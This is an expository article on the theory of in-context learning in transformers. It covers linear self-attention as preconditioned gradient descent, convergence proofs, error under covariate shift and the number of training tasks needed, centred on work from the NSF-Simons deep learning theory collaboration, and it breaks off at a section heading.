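# The theory of in-context learning from the NSF-Simons Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning

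## What is in-context learning, and why did this collaboration study it?

In-context learning is a trained transformer's ability to learn a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Transformers are the neural networks behind large language models, and in-context learning lets one model do many tasks it wasn't trained for separately. Researchers in the NSF-Simons Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning, chiefly Peter Bartlett's group at the University of California, Berkeley, asked how training produces this ability. They proved theorems about very simple transformers trained on many small regression problems.

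In a small example from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022), a language model receives the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" and completes it with "dog". The two finished pairs are the context, "chien" is the query, and the unstated task is translation from French to English.

The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a longer list, all with the same weights. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether such a model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognizes one from its training. The French example shows why this is hard to settle. A model trained on plenty of French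 can already translate "chien", so the two pairs may only indicate which familiar task to perform.

### Attention, the softmax and the MLP layer

A transformer represents each item of its prompt as a vector, called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which acts on each token separately.

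In the original design, from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the attention layer multiplies each token by three trained matrices to get a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (A token's query vector is different from the query at the end of a prompt.) To update a token, the layer computes a score for each token by taking the inner product of that token's key vector with the query vector of the token being updated. The softmax then turns the scores into weights by replacing each score $v_i$ with $\exp(v_i)/\sum_s \exp(v_s)$, so the weights are positive and add up to one. A score that exceeds another by 3 gets about twenty times its weight. Finally, the layer multiplies each value vector by its token's weight and adds up the results.

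The MLP layer multiplies each token by a matrix, sets the negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It applies the same operation to every token separately, so only attention can carry a label from one part of the prompt into a prediction at another.

The softmax makes the algebra awkward, because each weight depends on all the scores at once. Much of the theory therefore removes it. What remains is linear self-attention, where the weights are plain inner products and may be negative. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, write a prompt of $N$ input-label pairs as a matrix with one token per column:

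$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_N & x_{\text{query}} \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers and each $y_i$ is a single number. The layer computes

$$f(E) = E + W^{PV} E \cdot \frac{E^\top W^{KQ} E}{N},$$

where $W^{KQ}$ merges the key and query matrices and $W^{PV}$ merges the value matrix with a final projection. The zero under $x_{\text{query}}$ holds the place of the missing label, and the number that the layer writes there is its prediction. This is a long way from GPT-3: one layer, no softmax, no MLP. It is also simple enough to work out by hand.

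### Regression as a test bed

Garg and colleagues avoided the ambiguity of the French example by replacing words with numbers. For each training prompt, they drew a random weight vector $w$ in 20 dimensions, drew random inputs $x_i$ from a standard Gaussian distribution, and set each label to the inner product $y_i = \langle w, x_i\rangle$, so every prompt had its own task. They trained a small transformer from the GPT-2 family, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, to predict each label from the pairs before it. The model started from scratch and was trained on no text. They trained it on 64 fresh prompts at each of 500,000 steps, or about 32 million tasks, and then tested it on new ones.

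Linear regression is useful for studying in-context learning because statisticians already know the right answer, a reason given in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the context, recovers $w$ exactly once there are 20 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions. With noisy labels, the natural choice is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) still describes most of the existing theory as being about linear models.

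In the 2022 experiments, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always guessing zero scores 1. This was close to the error of least squares at every context length. The transformer could not have done this by recalling a weight vector from training, because even the best match among the 32 million it saw would have left an error of around 0.2. When Garg and colleagues restricted training to 10,000 distinct weight vectors, the best match would have left an error of about 0.5, yet the trained model did nearly as well as before. At least for this narrow class of tasks, the model was computing its answers from the context.

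The procedure worked less well on some kinds of input. Tripling the length of $w$ raised the error at 40 examples to only 0.028, but tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58. The model also did worse when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. It did about as well as least squares for the first 10 examples, but then its error stopped falling. Statisticians call a change in the distribution of the inputs covariate shift, and it became a recurring difficulty for the theory.

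Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on nonlinear functions. On random decision trees with 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard tree-learning program. On random two-layer neural networks, the transformer and a network trained on the same examples both had an error of 0.17.

Their definition of success is modest. A model in-context learns a class of functions, up to an error $\varepsilon$, if its average error on random prompts from that class is at most $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues point out that least squares itself meets this definition. The transformer is interesting because its procedure emerged from training on prompts, without anyone programming it, so the natural question is which procedure training produces.

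### One step of gradient descent

The simplest candidate is one step of gradient descent. Take a linear predictor with weights $w$ and measure its squared error on the context:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N \left(\langle w, x_i\rangle - y_i\right)^2$$

Its gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\langle w, x_i\rangle - y_i)\,x_i$. Start from $w = 0$ and the first term in the bracket vanishes. A step of size $\eta$ against the gradient then lands on

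$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i, \qquad \text{with prediction} \qquad \langle w_1, x_{\text{query}}\rangle = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i \langle x_i, x_{\text{query}}\rangle.$$

The fitted weights are proportional to the average of label times input.

For example, suppose the true weights are $(2, -1)$ and the context inputs are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, so the labels are $2$, $-1$ and $1$. The average of label times input is $(1, 0)$, which points in roughly the right direction, but no choice of $\eta$ scales it to $(2,-1)$. Least squares recovers the true weights exactly.

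Zhang and colleagues note that as the context grows, the average of label times input approaches $\Lambda w$. Here $\Lambda$ is the covariance of the inputs, the matrix that describes how they vary. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, with unit variance and no correlation, $\Lambda$ is the identity matrix and the step converges to $w$; otherwise it converges to the wrong answer, even with more examples.

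Even with ideal inputs, the step needs many examples to get close to the true weights. Garg and colleagues included the average of label times input among their baselines and found it far worse than the transformer. For standard Gaussian inputs and $\eta = 1$, its expected error on their scale is $(d+1)/N$, or about 0.53 with 40 examples in 20 dimensions, and the best step size lowers that only to about 0.34. Their transformer's error was 0.0006, so the twelve-layer model was not computing a single step of gradient descent from zero.

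### Transformers built by hand

For one layer of linear self-attention the match is much closer. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how to choose the weights so that the layer computes exactly this step. In the notation above, one such choice is

$$W^{KQ} = \begin{pmatrix} \eta I_d & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{PV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

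With this $W^{KQ}$, the layer gives token $i$ the weight $\eta\langle x_i, x_{\text{query}}\rangle / N$, which depends only on the inputs. With this $W^{PV}$, the layer multiplies each weight by the token's label and adds up the results, which gives the prediction of the gradient step. The query's own token adds nothing because its label slot holds a zero. Von Oswald and colleagues chose the signs so that the layer also subtracts the new prediction for each context input from that input's label. A second layer can then take another gradient step on the remainder.

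Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, studied a fuller transformer that includes softmax and MLP layers. They first showed that a single layer can perform some elementary operations, such as copying an entry from one token to another or multiplying two entries, and then chained these operations. A fixed number of layers can perform a gradient step on one example, using token vectors of length proportional to $d$. With length proportional to $d^2$, the same approach gives an exact ridge-regression update for one example.

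Constructions like these prove that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them, a distinction Akyürek and colleagues were careful to make. When they trained a 16-layer transformer on noiseless problems in eight dimensions, its predictions agreed closely with least squares and much less well with a single gradient step, which a model that deep can improve on.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained the single linear layer on ten-dimensional problems with ten examples each. After a correction for scale, the trained weights approximately matched the hand-built ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. This is good evidence, but not a proof, that training finds the construction when inputs vary equally in all directions. The layer's output depends on the product of $W^{PV}$ and $W^{KQ}$, so doubling one matrix and halving the other changes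 nothing. The training loss therefore has many lowest points and is not convex, and no general theorem guarantees that gradient descent reaches one of them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett supplied the proof for one linear layer in 2023, and also covered inputs that vary more in some directions than in others.

### The collaboration

Bartlett directs the NSF-Simons Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic research, chose it and one other collaboration, THEORINET, in a joint programme on the mathematical and scientific foundations of deep learning. THEORINET is led from Johns Hopkins University.

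The Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning* page lists eleven members of the Berkeley-led group:

| Institution | Members |
|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Peter Bartlett (director), Bin Yu |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Alexander Rakhlin, Elchanan Mossel, Nike Sun |
| Stanford University | Andrea Montanari |
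| University of California, San Diego | Mikhail Belkin |
| University of California, Irvine | Roman Vershynin |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Nathan Srebro |
| École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne | Emmanuel Abbé |
| Hebrew University | Amit Daniely |

A paper is tied to the collaboration if one of its authors is a listed member, or if it acknowledges NSF award DMS-2031883 or Simons Foundation award 814639. Many of the papers also have students and postdocs as authors.

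Each of the two teams was to receive $10 million over five years, according to NSF. Under NSF's call for proposals, the two funders would split the cost evenly, each giving up to $10 million across both projects. The NSF award to Berkeley is only part of the group's total. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists that award at $2 million, with a budget period from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2025.

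The group built its agenda on three hypotheses. The first is that overparametrization, having more parameters than a model needs to fit its data, makes optimization easier. The second is that models can interpolate, or fit their training data perfectly, and still do well on new data because of implicit regularization, a preference for simple solutions that comes from the training method and not from an explicit penalty. Classical statistics treats interpolation as a warning sign. The third is that depth lets a network build rich representations by composing simpler ones.

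None of them mentions language models or in-context learning, which is unsurprising because full proposals were due on 30 April 2020 and the GPT-3 paper came out in May. That summer, Bartlett complained more broadly in BigDATAwire's *UC Berkeley to Lead $10M NSF/Simons Foundation Project* (2020) that much successful practice in machine learning "contradicts a lot of our classical understanding of statistical methodology".

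In-context learning fits that complaint well, though it arrived too late for the proposal. The regression test bed turns a puzzling behaviour of language models into problems this group already had the tools to study: whether gradient descent finds a good solution when the loss is not convex, and how well the resulting predictor does on new data. The sister collaboration, THEORINET, was interested too. When the two groups met in September 2024 at the Simons Foundation's *2024 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting*, THEORINET's Rong Ge gave the opening talk, on what linear transformers can learn in context.

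## What does a one-layer transformer learn from many regression problems?

Zhang and colleagues found that training makes a single layer of linear self-attention perform one step of gradient descent with a correction matrix. The matrix depends on how the training inputs vary and how long the training prompts are. Their paper acknowledges both of the collaboration's awards, and the final version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

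### The training problem

Each training prompt is a matrix of the kind shown earlier, with $N$ examples and a query. For every prompt, Zhang and colleagues draw a new weight vector $w$ from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. They draw the inputs and the query from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Lambda$, which is the same for all prompts. The labels have no noise, so $y_i = \langle w, x_i\rangle$.

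The theorem makes two idealizations. It assumes unlimited tasks, so the layer trains on the average loss over all possible prompts:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left(\hat y - \langle w, x_{\text{query}}\rangle\right)^2,$$

where $\hat y$ is the layer's prediction. It also replaces ordinary gradient descent with gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps.

All the weights start at zero except the bottom-right entry of $W^{PV}$, which starts at a small number $\sigma$, and the top-left $d \times d$ block of $W^{KQ}$, which starts at $\sigma\,\Theta\Theta^\top$. $\Theta$ can be almost any random matrix, scaled so that the squared entries of $\Theta\Theta^\top$ add up to one. With $\Lambda = I$, 20 dimensions and 40 examples per prompt, $\sigma$ has to be below about 0.54.

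### What the trained layer computes

From such a start, gradient flow converges to a global minimum of the loss. Given a test prompt with $M$ examples, the trained layer then predicts

$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top A \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M y_i x_i\right), \qquad A = \left(\Big(1+\frac{1}{N}\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{N}\, I\right)^{-1}.$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr}\Lambda$ is the total variance of the inputs. The formula is the gradient step from the previous section with a matrix in place of the step size $\eta$. This is usually called preconditioned gradient descent. The matrix lengthens the step in directions where the inputs vary little and shortens it where they vary a lot.

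The matrix $A$ corrects the main flaw of the plain step, which is that the average of label times input approaches $\Lambda w$ instead of $w$. If the training prompts were long, $A$ is close to $\Lambda^{-1}$, so it nearly cancels $\Lambda$ and the prediction approaches $\langle w, x_{\text{query}}\rangle$ as the context grows.

Least squares also multiplies the same average by an inverse covariance, but it computes that covariance from the inputs in each prompt. The trained layer applies the same matrix $A$, stored in its weights, to every prompt. Most of the layer's failures come from this difference.

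The $1/N$ terms in $A$ come from the limited length of the training prompts. Write $\beta$ for the average of label times input over $N$ examples. The best fixed matrix satisfies the standard condition for a linear fit, $\mathbb{E}[\beta\beta^\top]A = \mathbb{E}[\beta w^\top]$. The right-hand side is $\Lambda$. On the left, a short calculation with Gaussian moments gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\beta\beta^\top] = \Big(1+\frac{1}{N}\Big)\Lambda^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{N}\,\Lambda,$$

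where the $1/N$ terms reflect the noise in $\beta$. Solving for $A$ gives the formula above. The layer therefore shrinks its predictions towards zero, and shrinks them more when the training prompts are short, because short prompts give noisier averages.

### Why training gets there

It is easy enough to find the best $A$ with algebra. The hard part is to show that gradient flow finds it, because the loss is not convex. The proof starts by writing the prediction in terms of the weights that affect it:

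$$\hat y = \begin{pmatrix} a^\top & v \end{pmatrix} \frac{EE^\top}{N} \begin{pmatrix} U \\ b^\top \end{pmatrix} x_{\text{query}}.$$

The row $(a^\top\; v)$ is the bottom row of $W^{PV}$, and the block with $U$ and $b$ is the first $d$ columns of $W^{KQ}$. Each term in the prediction includes the product of one weight from each matrix, so the prediction is quadratic in the weights.

The loss is not convex in the weights, because it rises between two of its lowest points, which a convex function cannot do. Flipping the sign of all the weights leaves the prediction unchanged, so the loss has minima on opposite sides of the origin. At the origin, halfway between them, the layer always predicts zero and the loss is higher.

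The vectors $a$ and $b$ start at zero and stay there. Every term in their gradients contains an odd number of factors of $w$, and since $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, the terms average to zero. This leaves the number $v$ and the matrix $U$, and the prediction becomes $v\,\beta^\top U x_{\text{query}}$. The loss is lowest exactly when $vU = A$. Many pairs $(v, U)$ satisfy this, but they all give the same predictions.

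One obstacle remains. At $v = 0$ and $U = 0$ the gradient vanishes although the loss is not at its minimum, so training could stall near this saddle point. Zhang and colleagues rule this out with a Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires that for some constant $\mu > 0$

$$\|\nabla L\|^2 \ge \mu\,(L - L_{\min}).$$

This inequality means that the gradient can be small only where the loss is already close to its minimum. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate $\|\nabla L\|^2$, so the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$, even if the loss is not convex.

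The inequality fails at the saddle, so the proof has to show that the path keeps away from it:

1. The flow preserves a balance between the two sets of weights. The starting weights satisfy $v^2 = \|U\|_F^2$, where $\|U\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $U$, and the equality holds throughout training.
2. When $\sigma$ is small enough, the starting loss is slightly below the loss from always predicting zero. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so $v$ can never reach zero, where the layer would predict zero for every query.
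3. Together, these facts keep $v$ above a fixed positive number. The inequality therefore holds along the whole path with a single $\mu$, and the weights converge to a minimum.

*Dynamical Behaviors of the Gradient Flows for In-Context Learning* (Lu, Lu and Nowicki, 2024) shows that when $a$ and $b$ are zero, the theorem's special start is not needed, because all starting values of $v$ and $U$ lead to $vU = A$ except for a set of probability zero. When all the weights can change, the equations are much messier, and the paper classifies the outcomes only for one-dimensional inputs.

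*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, by a separate group (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025), works out the path that training takes. From very small starting weights, the loss stays on a plateau near the saddle, then drops abruptly once. The single drop depends on merging the key and query matrices into $W^{KQ}$, as most of the theory does. If they stay separate, as in real transformers, the layer learns the directions of greatest variance first and the loss falls in several stages. In a simulation with four-dimensional inputs, there were four. Both versions end at the same predictor.

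### The concurrent result of Ahn and colleagues

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found the same matrix independently in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, which they posted slightly earlier. Their theorem for one layer shows that the preconditioned step with $A$ is a global minimum of the loss. It doesn't show that training reaches this minimum. Because of the saddle at the origin, that needs a separate proof, which Zhang and colleagues added. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023), a third paper from that summer, also characterizes the minimum for one linear layer, under a different data distribution.

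Ahn and colleagues also studied deeper linear transformers. If the weights of an $L$-layer model have the same pattern of zeros as the one-layer solution, the model performs $L$ preconditioned gradient steps in a row. For two layers, with standard Gaussian inputs and a further symmetry condition, they proved that the best such model takes two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. For deeper models, they found only critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, and these may not be minima. In their three-layer experiments, training reached weights with the predicted structure and a loss close to zero.

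### How large the error is

The convergence theorem makes it possible to calculate the trained layer's error exactly. Zhang and colleagues did this for any kind of label, including nonlinear ones, as long as the inputs still have covariance $\Lambda$. The error is that of the best linear predictor plus two terms, one proportional to $1/M$ and the other to $1/N^2$. For noiseless linear tasks the best linear predictor makes no error, and the average squared error is at most

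$$\operatorname{tr}\Lambda \cdot \left(\frac{d+1}{M} + \frac{\kappa d^2 + 2d + 1}{N^2}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest.

The first term is sampling noise in the average of label times input, and it goes to zero as the test prompt grows. The second comes from the shrinkage in $A$, which differs from $\Lambda^{-1}$ by order $1/N$, so its squared error is of order $1/N^2$. A longer test prompt can't remove this term because $A$ was set during training. With unlimited examples, the prediction converges to $x_{\text{query}}^\top A\Lambda w$, where $A\Lambda$ is not the identity.

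Take $\Lambda = I$. The exact error, relative to always predicting zero, is then

$$\frac{(d+1)/M + (d+1)^2/N^2}{\left(1 + (d+1)/N\right)^2}.$$

In 20 dimensions with training prompts of 40 examples, $A$ is $1/(1 + 21/40) = 0.656$ times the identity. The table gives the error for this layer and for one trained on prompts ten times as long.

| Training length | Error at $M = 40$ | Error at $M = 400$ | Error as $M \to \infty$ |
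|---|---|---|---|
| $N = 40$ | 34% | 14% | 12% |
| $N = 400$ | 48% | 5% | 0.25% |

The 34% in the first cell is the error of the best single gradient step from zero with 40 examples, so training has found the ideal step size for that length. The layer uses the same step size on longer prompts, where its predictions settle at 65.6% of the true value. Squaring the 34.4% shortfall gives the 12% error that remains however long the prompt gets. The layer trained on longer prompts shrinks its predictions too little for a context of 40, so it does worse there than the first layer.

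Least squares would make no error in any of these cases. The claim in the paper's title, that trained transformers learn linear models in context, holds in the limit of long prompts. At the prompt lengths Garg and colleagues used, a single linear layer predicts much less accurately than either least squares or their twelve-layer transformer.

### When test prompts differ from training prompts

The prediction formula also shows which changes between training and test the layer can handle. It handles new kinds of task well. The weight vector $w$ can be anything, because the calculation doesn't require it to come from a Gaussian. Independent noise in the labels averages out over a long context, and if the labels are a nonlinear function of the inputs, the layer approaches the best linear fit.

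The layer also predicts well when only the query's distribution changes, provided the context is long enough. $A$ times the average is then close to $w$, and that estimate works for any query. With a short context, the layer can fail. For example, if $\Lambda = I$ and the query is at right angles to every input in the prompt, the layer predicts zero whatever $w$ is.

The layer can fail under covariate shift. Suppose all the inputs in a test prompt are $c$ times as large as in training. Each label is then also $c$ times as large, so the average of label times input grows by $c^2$, while $A$ still corrects for the old scale. The prediction is therefore about $c^2$ times the true value. If the inputs double, the layer predicts four times the right answer, and its squared error is nine times that of always predicting zero. Least squares is unaffected because its correction is computed from the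 inputs in the prompt.

This matches the weakness Garg and colleagues saw in their larger transformer, which handled larger weight vectors but not larger inputs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a model is not running least squares, even where its predictions look similar to those of least squares.

### Training on varied inputs

Varying the input covariance during training does not fully solve this problem, because the layer still applies the same matrix to every prompt, and no single matrix can be the inverse of every covariance. Zhang and colleagues studied this setting by giving each training prompt its own diagonal covariance matrix with random entries, and proved that gradient flow again converges to a global minimum.

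They worked out a case in which each variance comes from an exponential distribution with mean one. With unlimited examples in both training and test prompts, the learned matrix is one third of the identity, and the average prediction is a third of the true value. The matrix is this small because prompts with large variances contribute most to the squared error, and a small matrix reduces the error on those prompts. In a direction with variance $\lambda$, the layer recovers $\lambda/3$ of the true weight, so it is right only where the variance is 3. Its squared error is still a third of that from always predicting zero, even though the test covariances come from the same distribution as the training ones. This error comes from the architecture, so more data of the same sort won't remove it.

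### Experiments with GPT-2

Real transformers have more layers, a softmax and MLP layers, so they might adapt to the covariance of each prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a GPT-2 architecture of 12 layers and 8 attention heads, following the training procedure of Garg and colleagues. They used 20-dimensional inputs and training prompts of length 40, 70 and 100. At each length they trained one model with the identity covariance throughout and another with random variances drawn from an exponential distribution. They tested all six models on prompts with the identity covariance and on prompts with random covariances multiplied by 1, 4 or 9, which scales the inputs by 1, 2 or 3.

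The larger models were more robust than the linear layer:

- At scale 1, even the models trained on the identity covariance did well on random covariances.
- At scales 4 and 9 those models failed. The models trained on random covariances did better.
- At scale 9, no model matched least squares.

For comparison, the formula for the linear layer trained on random covariances gives about 6 times the error of always predicting zero at scale 4 and about 43 times at scale 9, even with unlimited examples. Varied training therefore helps a deep nonlinear transformer in a way it can't help a single linear layer. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports a similar benefit from drawing each variance uniformly between 0 and 2 during training.

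In the experiments, the error of the GPT-2 models spiked when a test prompt was longer than the training prompts, regardless of which covariances they had trained on. The theory does not predict this spike. For linear attention, *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that a longer test context can only lower the error.

Zhang and colleagues conjectured that the cause is GPT-2's positional encodings, vectors that the model adds to its tokens to mark their place in the prompt. Training adjusts the vector for a position only if some training prompt reaches it. The vectors for later positions keep their random starting values, which add noise to the examples there. The linear layer has no positional encodings, and its prediction doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

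Other work supports the conjecture. At about the same time, Ahuja, Panwar and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, removed the positional encodings from transformers trained on linear regression. This greatly improved performance on longer prompts, with almost no change at the lengths seen in training. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves that, with learned encodings, the attention score for the token that matters contains no learned information about position far enough past the training length. Neither result explains why the spike in the experiments was smaller on prompts with higher variance, a question Zhang and colleagues also left open.

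## How many training tasks are needed, and what can attention alone not learn?

A finite number of training tasks is enough to bring a linear attention layer close to the best matrix $A$. Wu, Zou and colleagues proved in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023) that this number can be far smaller than $d^2$, the number of entries in $A$, when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The paper appeared at ICLR 2024, lists Bartlett as an author, and acknowledges both of the collaboration's awards. A later paper from the same group found that attention alone handles a weight vector shared by all tasks poorly, even with extra training, and that an MLP layer solves the problem.

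### Training on T tasks

Wu and colleagues train on $T$ tasks, whereas the earlier convergence theorem assumed unlimited tasks. Each task supplies one prompt, and stochastic gradient descent takes one step per prompt, with a step size that shrinks during training. The labels now contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and each coordinate of a task's weight vector has variance $\psi^2$. The noise adds $\sigma^2/\psi^2$ to $\operatorname{tr}\Lambda$ in the formula for $A$, so the best layer shrinks its predictions more.

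They also simplify the layer by training $A$ directly. In the original layer, $A$ is a product of weights from two matrices, which makes the loss non-convex. Training $A$ directly makes the prediction linear in $A$ and the loss convex with a single minimum, which removes the saddle point that made the earlier proof hard. They leave open how many tasks the original layer needs.

### The effective dimension

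To see why $d^2$ entries may not need $d^2$ tasks, choose coordinates along the directions in which the inputs vary independently. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the inputs in direction $i$, and let $\tilde\lambda_j$ be the mean square of the average of label times input in direction $j$. If $A^*$ is the best matrix, the excess loss of any other matrix is

$$\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \tilde\lambda_j \left(A_{ij} - A^*_{ij}\right)^2.$$

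An entry with a small product $\lambda_i\tilde\lambda_j$ therefore has little effect on the loss. Its error also shrinks slowly, because a gradient step of size $\gamma$ multiplies it by $1 - \gamma\lambda_i\tilde\lambda_j$ on average. If the entry starts at zero and stays close to it, it picks up little noise from the training prompts.

The effective dimension counts the entries that training has had time to learn:

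$$D_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i,j} \min\left\{1,\; \left(T_{\text{eff}}\,\gamma_0\,\lambda_i\tilde\lambda_j\right)^2\right\}, \qquad T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{T}{\log T},$$

where $\gamma_0$ is the initial step size. Starting from $A = 0$, the bound on the excess loss has two terms. One is the error that would remain if each step used the exact average gradient over all tasks, and it shrinks as training continues. The other comes from having only $T$ tasks, and up to a constant it is

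$$\left(\psi^2\operatorname{tr}\Lambda + \sigma^2\right)\frac{D_{\text{eff}}}{T_{\text{eff}}}.$$

A larger initial step reduces the first term and increases the second.

Suppose the inputs have 100 dimensions, with variances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With $\psi = \sigma = 1$, prompts of 200 examples, 100,000 tasks and an initial step size of 0.1, the effective dimension is about 21, although $A$ has 10,000 entries. Adding another 900 dimensions that continue this pattern would barely change the effective dimension, because the inputs hardly vary in them.

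Equal variances are the worst case. All the products $\lambda_i\tilde\lambda_j$ are then the same, so with enough training every entry counts toward $D_{\text{eff}}$, which equals $d^2$. The bound becomes $d^2/T$, up to logarithmic factors, so in 100 dimensions it is useful only when $T$ is well above 10,000.

This is an upper bound, and it applies to training that scores one query per task. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) finds that with equal variances, a total number of prompts proportional to $d$ can be enough if prompt length and the number of prompts per training step also grow in proportion to $d$.

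Wu and colleagues describe the number of tasks needed as independent of the dimension. That is fair for variances that fall quickly, but the context length still matters. For the halving variances, they simplify the bound to

$$\frac{N^2 + \log^2 T_{\text{eff}}}{T_{\text{eff}}},$$

which doesn't contain $d$. This version requires $T_{\text{eff}}$ to be much larger than $N^3$, or 8 million for prompts of 200 examples.

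*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier bound that covers a much wider class of models. It studies multi-layer transformers that use ReLU in place of the softmax, and shows that with suitable weights they can carry out least squares, ridge regression, logistic regression and other standard methods. One such transformer can fit ridge regressions with several penalties to part of the context and use the rest to choose between them.

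Bai and colleagues assume that training finds the transformer with the lowest loss on a finite set of prompts, subject to limits on its size. They use uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between training loss and true loss for every transformer in the class at once, so their bound grows with the number of parameters. Wu and colleagues get a sharper bound by tracking one algorithm as it trains one simple layer, which their convex form makes possible.

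### How close the layer comes to ridge regression

Even a perfectly trained layer might be a poor predictor, so Wu and colleagues compare it with the best predictor for these tasks, ridge regression with the right penalty. Both methods multiply the average of label times input by a matrix. Let $\hat\Lambda$ be the covariance computed from the inputs in the prompt. The matrices are

$$\text{ridge:}\;\; \left(\hat\Lambda + \frac{\sigma^2/\psi^2}{M} I\right)^{-1} \qquad \text{layer:}\;\; \left(\Big(1+\frac{1}{N}\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda + \sigma^2/\psi^2}{N} I\right)^{-1}.$$

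The layer uses a fixed covariance, so it makes errors that ridge regression avoids. The extra $\operatorname{tr}\Lambda$ shrinks the prediction to compensate. If the signal $\psi^2\operatorname{tr}\Lambda$ is no larger than the noise $\sigma^2$, and $M = N$, the layer's penalty is at most twice that of ridge regression. Under the same signal condition, Wu and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same excess risk up to constant factors when $M$ is close to $N$. Excess risk is the average squared error beyond the noise in the query's own label.

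Noiseless problems don't meet the condition. In them, the only error comes from using a fixed covariance, and ridge regression can remove it completely. This is why the layer in the earlier noiseless example was still 34% off after 40 examples in 20 dimensions, where least squares is exact. By the theorem, the layer is nearly optimal when noisy labels would limit any method.

A mismatch between training and test length also increases the excess risk. Suppose $\psi = \sigma = 1$ and the variances decay as $1/i^2$. With a test prompt of 100 examples, ridge regression can usefully estimate the weights in the first 10 directions, where the variance is above about 1/100. Each of these directions adds about 1/100 to the excess risk, for a total of about 0.1.

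A layer trained on prompts of 400 examples effectively uses a cutoff of 1/400, which includes 20 directions. With only 100 examples, each direction still adds about 1/100 to the excess risk, for a total of about 0.2. These figures leave out constant factors, but the ratio grows as the square root of $N/M$. The increase is smaller when the variances halve from one direction to the next, because lowering the cutoff to a quarter of its value then adds only two directions.

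### Experiments with finite numbers of tasks

Wu and colleagues trained the simplified layer in 100 dimensions with $M = N = 200$, noise variance 1 and between 10 and 100,000 tasks. They tried variances decaying as $1/2^i$ and as $1/i^2$. In both cases, the error fell toward that of the best ridge regression as the number of tasks grew. With 100,000 tasks, changing the dimension from 10 to 100 made little difference. These runs used far fewer tasks than the simplified bound requires, so the layer seems to learn faster than the bound guarantees.

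In a separate test with 20 dimensions and training prompts of 40 examples, the layer performed nearly as well as ridge regression on test prompts of about 40 examples but fell behind on much shorter ones, as the theory predicts.

They also changed how the labels depend on the inputs. Replacing Gaussian noise with uniform noise of the same variance had little effect. Passing $\langle w, x\rangle$ through a sigmoid made the layer do much worse, and squaring it was worse still. The last result is unsurprising because, for Gaussian inputs with mean zero, a squared label has no linear relation to the input, so the average of label times input is zero in expectation.

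Finally, they trained a three-layer transformer with two attention heads on 20-dimensional problems with variances decaying as $1/i^4$. Its error also approached that of ridge regression as the number of tasks increased. Besides using a different architecture from the theorem's, this run trained on 64 prompts per task instead of one.

### What changes when tasks repeat

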